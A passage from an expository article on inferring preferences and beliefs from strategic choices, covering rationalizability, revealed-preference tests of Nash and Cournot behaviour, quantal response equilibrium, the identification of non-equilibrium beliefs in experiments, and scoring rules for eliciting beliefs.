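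*Equivalence between best responses and undominated* extends the theorem to players who choose from a continuous range, such as any price up to some limit. With several opponents, the theorem may have to allow beliefs in which the opponents' actions are correlated, and lecture slides from Columbia University state it with such beliefs.

Dominance is a weak test. In the earlier example, Ben's absence from the staff meeting rules out only that he would rather attend whether or not anyone else does.

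The observer could also assume that the players know one another to be rational, though this may not reveal more about their preferences. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce independently worked out the consequences of this assumption. They call an action rationalizable if a player can justify it with a belief under which the others also choose rationally, based on beliefs they can justify in the same way, and so on without end. When everyone's payoffs are known, this requirement can rule out actions. In the example above, B and R are the only rationalizable actions after C becomes available.

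But it often leaves a lot open even then. Bernheim describes a game with four actions for each player and just one equilibrium, in which both take their second action and get 3. Their first and third actions are rationalizable too. Each is the best reply to an action of the opponent's, which is itself the best reply to an action of the player's, and so on until the chain returns to the action it started from. Two players who each chose between their first and third actions at random would average 3.5, more than they get in equilibrium.

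An observer who doesn't know the opponents' payoffs learns nothing more from a single game by assuming that the opponents are rational. Whatever Row believes about Column's choice, Column could be indifferent between L and R, which would make either choice rational.

Bernheim argued more broadly that rationality alone doesn't make players' beliefs match one another's behaviour. He borrowed Thomas Schelling's example of two people who have to meet in New York without having arranged where. Natives tend to go to Grand Central Station and tourists to the Empire State Building, so people of the same kind usually find each other. If a native has to meet a tourist and each knows what the other is, it isn't clear where either should go. Bernheim wrote that a similar puzzle, whether to expect an opponent to follow convention, is a question "of psychology, not rationality."

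### Testing equilibrium when nobody knows the payoffs

In a Nash equilibrium each player's action is a best response to what the others actually do, so players who know they are in one have equilibrium beliefs. Much of applied game theory assumes that people play this way. Could an observer refute this assumption without knowing the players' preferences? Ray and Zhou (2000), in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, observe that a prediction can fail because the players don't behave as the theory requires or because the theorist got their preferences wrong. If the preferences were a guess, a successful prediction doesn't establish that the players behave as the theory requires either.

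Without further restrictions, any choices in a game can be explained as an equilibrium by assuming that every outcome has a payoff of zero for everybody, as Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games*. To avoid this, they count a choice as explained only if it is strictly better than the alternatives.

Ledyard (1986), in *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium*, found that equilibrium implies very little even when an observer knows how each player ranks the outcomes. The observer doesn't know how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another. The players have private information, and in equilibrium each has correct beliefs about how the others' actions depend on the others' private information. Ledyard proved that any actions that aren't dominated form an equilibrium for some utilities that preserve the players'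 rankings.

Suppose staying at home has a utility of 1, going out has a utility of 2 in company and 0 alone, and company turns up one time in ten. Going out then has an expected utility of only 0.2, so someone who goes out anyway seems to have the wrong belief about how often company turns up. If the utility of company is 20 instead of 2, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but going out has an expected utility of 2 and the belief can be correct. Ledyard concluded that equilibrium restricts behaviour only when it is combined with assumptions about utilities and prior beliefs.

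Richer data make the theory easier to refute. Yves Sprumont's *On the testable implications of collective choice theories* (2000) assumes that an observer sees what the players do under every possible restriction of their menus, while their preferences stay the same. The observer also sees all the equilibria of each restricted game, which excludes the all-zero explanation. Sprumont found two conditions that such data satisfy if and only if some preferences make the observed choices the Nash equilibria of each game. Roughly, if the players choose a pair of actions, they must still choose it when other actions are removed, and if they choose the same pair from two different sets of menus, they must still choose it when those menus are merged.

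This works because in some of the restricted games only one player has more than one option. If Column can play only L, Row has nothing to form beliefs about, and the choice reveals what Row prefers against L, as in the theory of the shopper. The observer can then check whether Row makes the same choice in larger games in which Column plays L. Barman and colleagues give the smallest example of a failure. Row picks the top action when Column is free to choose and chooses L, but the bottom action when L is Column's only option. No payoffs make both outcomes strict equilibria. The first choice might still have been rational if Row had expected R, so the data refute only the combination of rational choice and correct beliefs.

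Data can pass tests of this sort without showing much about how the players feel about each other. Sprumont proved that when two people settle on a single outcome in every situation, any data that fit non-cooperative play also fit cooperation, meaning that no other available outcome would have been better for both. Barman and colleagues looked at data with one observation for each pair of menus, where any two pairs are either nested or do not overlap. If any payoffs explain such data, so do payoffs under which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

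### When players move in turn

Ray and Zhou studied games in which players move one after another and see all earlier moves. Their observer sees how the full game ends and how each version with some branches removed ends, but never sees what players would have done at points they didn't reach.

Suppose Mia decides whether to stay at home or go to the cinema with Tom, who then picks a comedy or a thriller. When both films are showing, Tom picks the thriller. The observer also sees evenings when only one film is showing. In each row below, Mia stays at home when both are showing.

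| Only the thriller is showing | Only the comedy is showing | Why might she stay at home when both are? |
|---|---|---|
| She stays at home | She goes | She foresees that Tom will pick the thriller |
| She goes | She stays at home | She wrongly expects Tom to pick the comedy |
| She goes | She goes | No belief about Tom explains it |

The top row is Ray and Zhou's example with the details changed. An observer who treated Mia and Tom as one person would find a cycle, since "they" choose the comedy over home, home over the thriller and the thriller over the comedy. The same choices make sense as a game between two people.

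Ray and Zhou assume that players correctly foresee how others will respond at every later point, including points the game never reaches. They proved that data fit this assumption, called subgame-perfect equilibrium, exactly when three conditions hold. No player's choices between pairs of outcomes may form a cycle. If play passes through some point on its way to an outcome, play that starts from that point must lead to the same outcome. And each move must lead to an outcome that the player would choose over the one that would have followed any other move. The bottom two rows break the last condition, because Mia stays at home even though she would choose the thriller over home.

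Ray and Snyder (2003), in *Observable Implications of Nash and Subgame-Perfect Behavior in Extensive Games*, distinguish those two rows. The middle row is still consistent with a Nash equilibrium. If Mia expects Tom to pick the comedy, she is right to stay at home, and because she does, she never finds out that she was mistaken about him. In the bottom row, staying at home is dominated. Their conditions also identify the player and the point in the game where the inconsistency occurs. But to tell these cases apart, an observer needs the evenings with only one film showing, and these may never occur outside a laboratory.

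Even complete data don't reveal everything players want. Ray and Zhou note that a player's choices never show which of two outcomes she prefers if she can't move from one to the other by changing her own action alone. The same is true in the equation for Dina. If both of her utilities when Omar is in the office fall by 10, $a$ and $b$ don't change, and neither does her behaviour. Someone who knew $a$, $b$ and $B$ exactly could predict when she would go in, but not whether she would be glad or sorry if Omar took a job elsewhere.

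Many payoff functions usually fit the same play, so some computer scientists have started to look for the whole set. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this set, for agents who act repeatedly, as all the reward functions under which their observed policies form a Nash equilibrium. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) studies how to estimate such sets from samples of play. Both papers assume that the agents are in equilibrium, so the sets would be larger if the agents' beliefs about each other could be wrong.

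### Testing oil producers

Researchers can rarely vary the options that anyone chooses from in a real market. *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model* (Carvajal, Deb and colleagues, 2013) presents a test that needs only the market price and each firm's output on a few dates. In the Cournot model, firms selling the same product each choose how much to produce, the price depends on their total output, and each firm's output maximizes its profit given the others' output. The observer doesn't know the firms' costs, but assumes that each firm's cost function stays the same. Demand may change in any way between dates, as long as higher total output never raises the price.

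With no more than that, almost any data fit, just as in Ledyard's theorem. The test becomes informative if marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, never falls as output rises. Carvajal and colleagues illustrate this with two firms:

| | Price | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier date | 4 | 60 | 110 |
| Later date | 10 | 50 | 100 |

When a firm maximises its profit, the gap between the price and its marginal cost is proportional to its output, and the proportion is the same for every firm in the market. On the later date firm 2's gap was at most 10, since its marginal cost can't be negative. Firm 1 produced half as much, so its gap was at most 5 and its marginal cost was at least 5. Firm 1 produced more on the earlier date, so its marginal cost was at least 5 then too. But the price on that date was only 4, so the firm would have made more money by producing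 less.

Carvajal and colleagues applied the test to monthly figures for crude oil from January 1973 to April 2009, covering twelve members of the OPEC cartel and seven other countries. They split the data into short periods and small groups of countries, so that changes in costs would be less likely to make the data fail the test. Among pairs of OPEC members observed for three months, 28 per cent of the 28,644 data sets contradicted the model. Among groups of three observed for six months, 89 per cent did. The rates were higher for countries outside OPEC, at 44 and 98 per cent.

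Countries outside the cartel failed the test more often, so failure alone is hardly a sign of collusion. Costs may have shifted within a few months, or some production figures may have been wrong, which the test does not allow for. Producers may also have misjudged how much the others would pump.

Passing the test also wouldn't show what firms believe about each other. Carvajal and colleagues consider firms that act as if total output would change by some multiple of any change in their own. In the Cournot model the multiple is 1, because each firm takes the others' output as given. Their test can detect that the multiple differs between firms. If it is the same for all of them, the prices and outputs would fit 1, 3 or any other positive number equally well.

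### Players who make noisy choices

All these tests treat a single inconsistent choice as a failure, though people's choices vary from day to day. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium, introduced in 1995, allows for this variation. Players have taste shocks or make mistakes, as in the equation for Dina, but have correct beliefs about how often the others take each action. By 2004 the model had fitted the results of so many experiments that Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed replacing Nash equilibrium with it as the standard benchmark.

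Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, asked how impressive this fit is. They assumed an observer who knows the payoffs and sees how often each player takes each action in one game. They proved that the model can match any frequencies, as long as every action is sometimes played. This holds even if the shocks to different actions are independent and average zero.

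Suppose a player takes an action 90 per cent of the time although its average payoff is 1 lower than the alternative's. A shock to that action's payoff can explain this if it is +1.5 nine times out of ten and −13.5 otherwise. The shock averages zero, and when it is positive it more than makes up for the loss of 1. So if $F$ is unknown as well, the equation for Dina has a fourth unknown. Haile and colleagues conclude that the choice probabilities from one game contain no information about unknown payoffs, even if beliefs are correct.

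Researchers nearly always assume logit shocks, which makes the model testable. How much behaviour the model rules out depends on the game. With three or more actions, the logit form can exclude most patterns of behaviour, but in a symmetric game with two actions it may exclude very little. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) finds something similar for a more general model, which is untestable when the distribution of shocks is unrestricted but testable when the distribution of each action's shock is fixed and only the dependence between shocks is left open.

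Haile and colleagues think it more promising to compare behaviour across related games, assuming the shocks have the same distribution in each. One way is to change the player's options. Removing an option can't make the remaining ones less popular when a person chooses alone, but it can in a game, because the opponents may respond, as Column did when C was added. Haile and colleagues therefore suggest using an opponent who has no reason to respond because their own payoffs don't depend on what the player does.

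Another way is to change only the opponent's payoffs. If an experimenter pays Omar extra to go in on Fridays and leaves Dina's payoffs unchanged, her shocks plausibly keep the same distribution. The experimenter knows Dina's payoffs and can use Omar's new attendance to work out whether her expected gain from going in has risen. If it has, and her beliefs are correct, she must go in more often.

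## Which assumptions about beliefs make preferences recoverable?

Dina's attendance record gave the observer one equation, $a + bB = 0.405$, with three unknowns. Sometimes an observer can fill one of them in. Suppose Omar was once on leave for several months, and Dina, who knew he was away, went in on 12 per cent of Fridays. Then $F(a) = 0.12$ and $a = -2$, so on average she prefers staying at home to sitting in the office alone. Now that Omar is back she goes in on 60 per cent of Fridays, and the observer wants to know $b$, the difference his company makes to her:

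$$b = \frac{0.405 + 2}{B}$$

The answer still depends on what she expects Omar to do, and the observer has to assume something about that. *An empirical model of non-equilibrium behavior in games* (Kline, 2018) explains that some such assumption is unavoidable because infinitely many rules for playing games fit everything an observer has seen a person do, and these rules predict different choices in games the person hasn't played yet.

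### Assuming that beliefs are correct

An observer who assumes equilibrium beliefs can set $B$ to Omar's actual attendance rate, which is also 60 per cent of Fridays, so $B$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 4.0. Recent work still relies on this assumption. In *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (2026), people "correctly anticipate other agents' actions in expectation". *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025) lets players learn more at a cost but keeps Nash equilibrium.

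Without Omar's leave, assuming correct beliefs would still give only one equation for $a$ and $b$. *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* (2016) found that equilibrium alone can explain almost any choice probabilities. Economists usually get the missing equations from a variable that affects only one player's payoffs, such as a bonus that only Omar receives. Sometimes the data supply more equations than economists need. Johannes Hoelzemann, Ryan Webb and Erhao Xie found in a Bank of Canada working paper (2024) that this happens under quantal response equilibrium, and they used the extra equations to test the theory.

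The assumption is easier to defend for two colleagues who have shared an office for years than for two who have just met. Xie (2018), in *Inference in Games Without Nash Equilibrium*, points out that conditions often change too much for players to learn from experience, and that many games have several equilibria. If Dina and Omar each want to go in only when the other does, it is an equilibrium for both to always go in and another for both to always stay at home. On the first Friday, neither knows which to expect.

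### Assuming the payoffs instead

Experimenters who equate utility with money can infer the belief instead. An observer who knew that $a$ was −2 and $b$ was 4 could work out from Dina's attendance that $B$ was 0.6. This doesn't recover her preferences, since the observer had to know them already.

Equating utility with money can also make cautious people look pessimistic. Suppose a player can take €6 for certain, or choose an action that pays €15 if the others cooperate and nothing if they don't. She thinks the chance of cooperation is one half, and she takes the €6. If her utility is the square root of the money, she'll make that choice whenever she puts the chance below 0.63. An analyst who assumes her utility is proportional to money would wrongly conclude that she puts it below 0.4. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (2026) describes a general version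 of this problem, in which the choices of risk-averse players look like those of risk-neutral players whose beliefs conflict with one another.

Some experimenters try to make subjects' utility proportional to their payoffs by paying them in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, because expected utility is proportional to the chance of winning. But Aguirregabiria and Xie cite Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, who reanalysed one such experiment and found that the subjects still didn't behave as if their utility were proportional to the payoffs.

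### Assuming how people reason

Level-k models assume that each player reasons through a fixed number of steps, instead of assuming that her beliefs are correct. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, and modellers usually assume that she picks an action at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 opponents, a level-2 player to level-1 opponents, and so on. In cognitive-hierarchy models, a player thinks she faces a mixture of all the lower levels.

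If Dina is level 1, she thinks Omar will go in with probability 0.5. If she is level 2, she works out what he would do if he thought she chose at random. Suppose his average gain from going in is −0.5 if she stays home and 1 if she doesn't, and he has logit shocks too. A level-1 Omar would then go in with probability $F(0.25)$, or 0.56.

So each level implies a value for $B$, but the observer has to know Dina's level, and choices often don't reveal it. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a paper on measuring how deeply language models reason about other players, points out that an action reveals a player's level only if different levels take different actions. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, had 394 students choose strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains in any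 single round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A student who chose to defect in every round might be level 1 and expect the others to choose strategies at random, or level 2 and expect them always to defect. Gill and Rosokha needed the students' reports of their beliefs to tell these apart.

People may also not stick to one way of reasoning. Kline took the payoffs in a guessing-game experiment as known and estimated how often subjects used each of several rules. The most common type made up about 44 per cent of subjects. These subjects used no strategic reasoning in about 49 per cent of their guesses, only avoided dominated guesses in about 31 per cent, and used level-k reasoning or Nash equilibrium in about 21 per cent.

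*Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition* (Aguirregabiria, 2020) notes that level-k assumptions have consequences an observer can check. For example, a level-1 player ignores her opponent's payoffs, so if Dina goes in more often after Omar is promised a bonus for coming, she isn't level 1.

### Assuming only that players are rational

Suppose Dina knows Omar's payoffs and knows that he is rational, but doesn't know what he expects her to do. He will go in with probability $F(-0.5)$, or 0.38, if he is sure she'll stay at home, and $F(1)$, or 0.73, if he is sure she'll go in. The probability she assigns to his going in must be between these numbers, which gives the observer a range for $b$. This is a version of rationalizability with private shocks. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer (2008), in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games*, replaced Nash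 equilibrium with rationalizability in three games and worked out what an observer could learn at each level of rationality.

| What the observer assumes about Dina's belief | $B$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| It is correct | 0.60 | 4.0 |
| She is level 1 | 0.50 | 4.8 |
| She is level 2 | 0.56 | 4.3 |
| She knows only Omar's payoffs and that he is rational | 0.38 to 0.73 | 3.3 to 6.4 |
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | at least 2.4 |

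Every row implies that Dina wants company, because the observer already knew from Omar's leave that she doesn't like going in alone. The assumptions about her belief affect only the observer's estimate of how much she wants it.

Dina may also know things that the observer doesn't. If Omar texts her every Thursday to say whether he's coming, her 60 per cent averages over two kinds of Friday. She still goes in on 12 per cent of the Fridays when he stays at home, so she must go in on 92 per cent of the others, and $b$ is about 4.4. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris's Bayes correlated equilibrium allows for all such possibilities. A mediator who knows everything relevant recommends an action to each player, and any pattern of recommendations is possible as long as the players want to follow them. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) uses the version for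 a single decision maker, because its predictions don't depend on what the observer thinks the decision maker knows.

This generality widens the range of possible preferences. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) simulated two firms deciding whether to enter a market, and found that the set of payoffs consistent with their behaviour shrank as the assumptions about their information became stronger. Bayes correlated equilibrium also doesn't allow for mistaken beliefs, because it leaves open what the players know but assumes they draw the right conclusions from it.

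### Changing only the opponent's payoffs

Aguirregabiria and Xie's approach allows players to be wrong about each other. It relies on an exclusion restriction, which requires a variable that changes what a player expects of others without changing her own payoffs. Suppose that Omar has never been on leave, so $a$ is unknown again. An experimenter offers him a low, a medium and a high bonus for going in, and tells Dina about each one. Dina's payoffs stay the same, but she goes in on 40, 60 and 80 per cent of Fridays respectively.

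Write $S_t$ for the inverse of $F$ at her choice probability under bonus $t$. With logit shocks this is $\ln(P_t/(1-P_t))$, so $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are −0.405, 0.405 and 1.386. The equation for Dina becomes

$$S_t = a + bB_t$$

Subtracting the equation for the low bonus from the other two removes $a$:

$$S_2 - S_1 = b(B_2 - B_1), \qquad S_3 - S_1 = b(B_3 - B_1)$$

Dividing one by the other removes $b$:

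$$\frac{S_3-S_1}{S_2-S_1} = \frac{B_3-B_1}{B_2-B_1} = \frac{1.792}{0.811} = 2.21$$

The high bonus changed Dina's belief 2.21 times as much as the medium bonus did. The observer can conclude this without knowing anything about what she wants, as long as her choices respond to the bonus.

Her preferences and beliefs are still free up to two constants, her belief under the low bonus and the change in it under the medium one. Call these $\mu = B_1$ and $\lambda = B_2 - B_1$. Then

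$$b = \frac{S_2-S_1}{\lambda}, \qquad a = S_1 - \frac{\mu}{\lambda}(S_2-S_1), \qquad B_3 = \mu + 2.21\lambda$$

Any $\mu$ and $\lambda$ that keep all three beliefs between 0 and 1 fit her behaviour perfectly. Here are three of the possibilities, with rounded numbers:

| | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $B_3$ | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina wants company | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 | −2 | 4 |
| Dina wants the office to herself | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 2 | −4 |
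| Dina wants company, but less strongly | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.76 | −0.68 | 2.70 |

If her beliefs are correct under two of the bonuses, the observer can get both constants from Omar's attendance. For example, if he goes in on 10 per cent of Fridays with the low bonus and 40 per cent with the medium one, and she expects this, only the last row is possible. That row also gives her belief under the high bonus, 0.76, which the observer doesn't have to assume is correct. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, by Aguirregabiria and Arvind Magesan, contains a similar result for players who interact repeatedly, which also requires knowing their beliefs at two points. In these calculations a belief can be an average over many people. *Identification of Non-Equilibrium Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data*, by Aguirregabiria and Xie (2021), also gives conditions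 for identifying each individual's utility and beliefs.

Without either constant, the observer can still conclude that Dina cares whether Omar is there, because her choices respond to his bonus. But the observer can't tell whether she wants him there, because the second row of the table has the same utilities as the first with their signs reversed and fits equally well.

In the laboratory, the observer can settle this by assuming that people prefer more money to less. If the experimenter pays a player less for going in than for staying at home when the other player stays at home, then $a$ must be negative, which rules out the second row. In Dina's office there may be no such payments, but the observer could assume she knows that a bonus for going in makes Omar more likely to go in. This also rules out the second row, where she thinks Omar is less likely to go in the more he stands to gain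 by it.

### Testing whether beliefs are correct

The ratio also tests for equilibrium beliefs. If Dina is right about Omar under all three bonuses, the changes in his attendance must have the same ratio as the changes in her beliefs. Attendance of 10, 40 and 76 per cent passes the test. Attendance of 10, 40 and 90 per cent gives a ratio of 2.67, so she must have been wrong about him under at least one of the bonuses.

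Someone can pass this test with badly mistaken beliefs, as long as her beliefs are a straight-line function of the truth. If Omar's attendance is 40, 60 and 85 per cent, the Dina who wants the office to herself passes, although she believes the exact opposite of the truth. So does someone who always overestimates his attendance by ten percentage points. Aguirregabiria and Xie therefore add a test that can detect reversed beliefs by assuming that more money is better.

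The test also depends on the distribution of the shocks. The ratio is 2.21 under the logit form, but it would be 2.16 with normally distributed shocks and 2.71 with the exponential distribution that Aguirregabiria and Xie also use. An observer who assumed the exponential form would find almost no evidence against beliefs that the test rejects under the logit form.

Xie's (2022) *Nonparametric Identification of Incomplete Information Discrete Games with Non-equilibrium Behaviors* gives a test that works for any distribution of Dina's shocks. The experimenter also varies Dina's own payoffs, for instance with a voucher for going in. Without the voucher, she goes in on 40, 60 and 80 per cent of Fridays at three levels of Omar's bonus. With the voucher, three other levels produce the same percentages. The observer doesn't know the values of $S$, but they are the same three numbers with and without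 the voucher, provided the voucher doesn't affect the distribution of her shocks. The ratio of changes in her beliefs must therefore be the same in both cases. If her beliefs are correct, the ratio of changes in Omar's attendance must also be the same.

Xie proved that if beliefs are correct under a limited number of conditions, the observer can also recover the payoffs, the shocks and, with two players, the beliefs. He argues that players may predict each other well in conditions they have met before and badly in new ones. That is plausible, but the observer has to know which conditions are familiar to the players.

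### Matching pennies

Aguirregabiria and Xie applied their test to an experiment that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published in 2001. Fifty students at the University of Virginia played matching pennies, half as Row and half as Column. Each player chose one of two actions, called heads and tails here. Column earned 80 cents if the choices differed and 40 if they matched. Row earned 40 cents if they differed and 80 if both chose tails. Everyone played three versions, which differed only in what Row earned if both chose heads.

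| Row's payment if both choose heads | Rows who chose heads | Columns who chose heads |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 48% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 96% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 8% | 80% |

Column's payments never changed, so the changes in Column's behaviour must come from beliefs about Row. With logit shocks, the ratio for the Columns is −0.93, and the corresponding ratio in the Rows' actual play is −0.83. Aguirregabiria and Xie could not reject the hypothesis that beliefs were correct in any of their tests, and every p-value was above 0.5.

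Because Column's payments are symmetric, the observer needs to know only one belief to work out the others. If the Columns were right about the Rows in the 320-cent version, and shocks are logit, their choices imply that they expected 12 per cent of Rows to choose heads in the 44-cent version (8 per cent did) and 52 per cent in the 80-cent version (48 per cent did). These are good predictions, but with only 25 people in each role, the test could easily have missed moderate errors.

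The Columns' success also doesn't show that they reasoned their way to an equilibrium. A level-1 Row, who thinks Column chooses at random, would choose heads in the 320-cent version, expecting an average of 180 cents rather than 60, and tails in the 44-cent version, expecting 60 rather than 42. Nearly all the Rows chose this way, so a level-2 Column, who expects Row to be level-1, would have predicted them well.

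The Row players' beliefs remain unknown, because their payments changed between versions. The 96 per cent who chose heads for a chance to win 320 cents may have expected the Column players to choose heads quite often, or may have valued 320 cents far more than 80.

### A coordination game

The other experiment, by Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels, gave clearer signs of mistaken beliefs. Players in groups of 4, 7 or 10 chose between a safe payment and a risky action. The risky action paid €15 if enough of the other players also chose it, and nothing otherwise. The threshold was one third, two thirds or all of the other players. The safe payment ranged from €1.50 to €13.50 in steps of €1.50. Combining the group sizes, thresholds and safe payments gave 81 versions. Aguirregabiria and Xie used the data from Frankfurt, where between 40 and 64 people played each version.

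No version changed only one player's payments. But changing the size of the group, or the share of others needed, affects how likely the risky action is to succeed without changing what a player earns from success or failure. These changes can therefore serve the same purpose as Omar's bonus. The relevant belief here is the probability that enough others will join in.

Aguirregabiria and Xie tested each safe payment separately under three distributions of the shocks. At €3, they rejected correct beliefs at the 5 per cent level under all three. They found weaker evidence against correct beliefs at €1.50 and €4.50, and mixed results for payments between €6 and €10.50. At €12 and €13.50 they couldn't reject correct beliefs at all. The estimates for groups of seven with a safe payment of €3 show the kind of mistake people made:

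| Share of the others needed | Estimated belief that enough will join | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Two thirds | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| All | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Aguirregabiria and Xie estimated that players were too pessimistic when coordination was easy and too optimistic when it was hard, but they had to assume that beliefs were correct in some of the versions. Where they could, they chose the three versions for which their test gave the least evidence against this assumption. The choice went wrong at least once, at €13.50, where the test found no problem but the estimated utility of that amount was inconsistent with more money being better. They took this as evidence that the beliefs they had assumed to be correct were not.

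They also found that utility was not proportional to money. Their estimated utility curve gets steeper up to a point and then flatter, as if people were drawn to risk when the safe payment was small and avoided it when the payment was large. Treating utility as proportional to money would overstate the value of payments below €7.50 and understate the value of larger ones. An experimenter who did this would have attributed some of the curve's effect on choices to the players' beliefs.

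### When one player has more options than the other

In his 2018 paper, Xie found a way to learn about preferences without assuming that beliefs are ever correct. Suppose Dina can stay at home, go in for half the day or go in for the whole day, while Omar still has only two options. Comparing each of her ways of going in with staying at home gives two equations:

$$S_{half} = a_{half} + b_{half}B, \qquad S_{full} = a_{full} + b_{full}B$$

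Both contain the same belief, so the observer can eliminate it:

$$\frac{S_{half}-a_{half}}{S_{full}-a_{full}} = \frac{b_{half}}{b_{full}}$$

This restricts only her payoffs, whatever she expects of Omar, and by itself it leaves many possibilities open. It is much more useful if Omar sometimes has no choice, as when he was on leave, because Dina's behaviour on those days reveals $a_{half}$ and $a_{full}$.

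| | Stays at home | Half day | Full day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar is on leave | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Omar can choose | 20% | 30% | 50% |

With logit shocks, $S$ is the logarithm of how often Dina chooses an option divided by how often she stays at home. When Omar is on leave, $S$ is −0.51 for a half day and −0.92 for a full day. When he can choose, it is 0.41 and 0.92. Subtracting the first pair from the second gives 0.92 for $b_{half}B$ and 1.83 for $b_{full}B$. Dina therefore wants company, and having Omar there makes twice as much difference to her on a full day as on a half day. Since $B$ can't be more than 1, $b_{full}$ is at least 1.83, and it could be far higher if she thinks he is unlikely to come.

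Xie developed this method for restaurant chains that have different numbers of outlets in different towns. He also showed that a similar method works when both players have the same number of options, if each has at least three and the other player's actions always affect a player's payoffs in the same proportions. Like Aguirregabiria and Xie's original method, this one requires the observer to know the distribution of the shocks. It also requires Dina's payoffs to be the same whether or not Omar is on leave. If she has to cover his work while he is away, the observer will misjudge how much she enjoys his company.

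## Does asking people what they believe solve the problem?

Suppose Dina said that she gave Omar a 40 per cent chance of going in under the low bonus and a 60 per cent chance under the medium one. If both figures accurately reported her beliefs, they would determine the two constants that her choices did not, and the observer would know that she wants company. Manski thinks economists should routinely collect figures like these, because the study of decisions under uncertainty "cannot prosper on choice data alone."

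Manski's case rests partly on how hard it is to form correct expectations. Someone deciding whether to go to university has to estimate how a degree will affect her earnings. Labour economists who study this question still disagree about the answer, so it would be surprising if teenagers got it right. Manski also showed that if young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what schooling will earn them, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

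### Fairness or fear of rejection

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way, and otherwise neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which many experimenters took as a sign that people like fairness. But a selfish proposer would also offer half if she thought responders would refuse anything less.

Manski illustrates this with six types of proposer, who here divide €12. Selfish proposers care only about their own money. Fair proposers care equally about both players and maximise the product of the two payments. Either kind may hold any of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance depends on the offer $c$.

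| Believed chance that the responder accepts | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| $1/2 + c/12$, up to 1 | €3 | €6 |
| $c/(12-c)$, up to 1 | €6 | €6 |
| $c/12$ | €6 | €8 |

Four of the six types offer half. If the observer learns that a proposer holds the first or third belief, her offer shows whether she is selfish or fair. With the second belief, selfish and fair proposers both offer €6, so the observer can't tell which she is, even with a perfectly accurate report of her belief. As with Dina, measuring beliefs helps most when the observer also sees choices made under several different beliefs.

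### Paying for honest answers

Survey researchers usually just ask. Experimenters often pay for accuracy, using a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment according to what the person reported and what then happened. Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, trace the most common one, the quadratic rule, to a 1950 proposal for rewarding weather forecasters. If someone reports a probability $r$ that an event will happen, she gets $1-(1-r)^2$ if it does and $1-r^2$ if it doesn't. When her real belief is $p$, she expects

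$$p\,[1-(1-r)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-r^2] = 1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on her report, and it costs her nothing when $r = p$. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payment, should therefore tell the truth. But the incentive is weak. If the top payment is €10, a report that is wrong by ten percentage points costs her 10 cents on average.

Risk aversion moves reports towards one half. Someone who believes the chance is 0.8 and reports it honestly gets 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Reporting 0.74 gets her 0.93 or 0.45 instead, which is safer. If her utility is the square root of the money, 0.74 is about her best report, and the observer will think she is less confident than she is.

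Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, avoid this by paying people in chances of winning a fixed prize, like the experimenters who pay in lottery tickets. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the person wins if her squared error is smaller than that number. An honest report of 0.8 gives her a 96 per cent chance of winning if the event happens and a 36 per cent chance if it doesn't, or 84 per cent overall. No other report gives her a better chance, so she should be honest whatever her attitude to risk. When Hossain and Okui tried the rule with urns of known contents, people's reports were closer to the true probabilities than under the quadratic rule.

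Many experimenters adopted the binarised rule, but showing people its exact incentives can make their reports less truthful. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the chance that a red urn had been selected and asked them to report it back. They told all the students that honesty would maximise their chance of winning 8 dollars. Students who also saw the exact chances attached to every possible report gave false answers 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.7 per cent for those who did not. When the true chance was not one half, students who saw the figures gave more false answers than true ones, usually by shifting their reports towards one half.

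Risk aversion didn't predict who did this. The figures themselves seem to have tempted students. A student who knows the chance of red is 0.8 and reports 0.7 lowers her chance of winning from 96 to 91 per cent if the urn is red, and raises it from 36 to 51 per cent if it is blue. Her overall chance of winning falls by only one percentage point.

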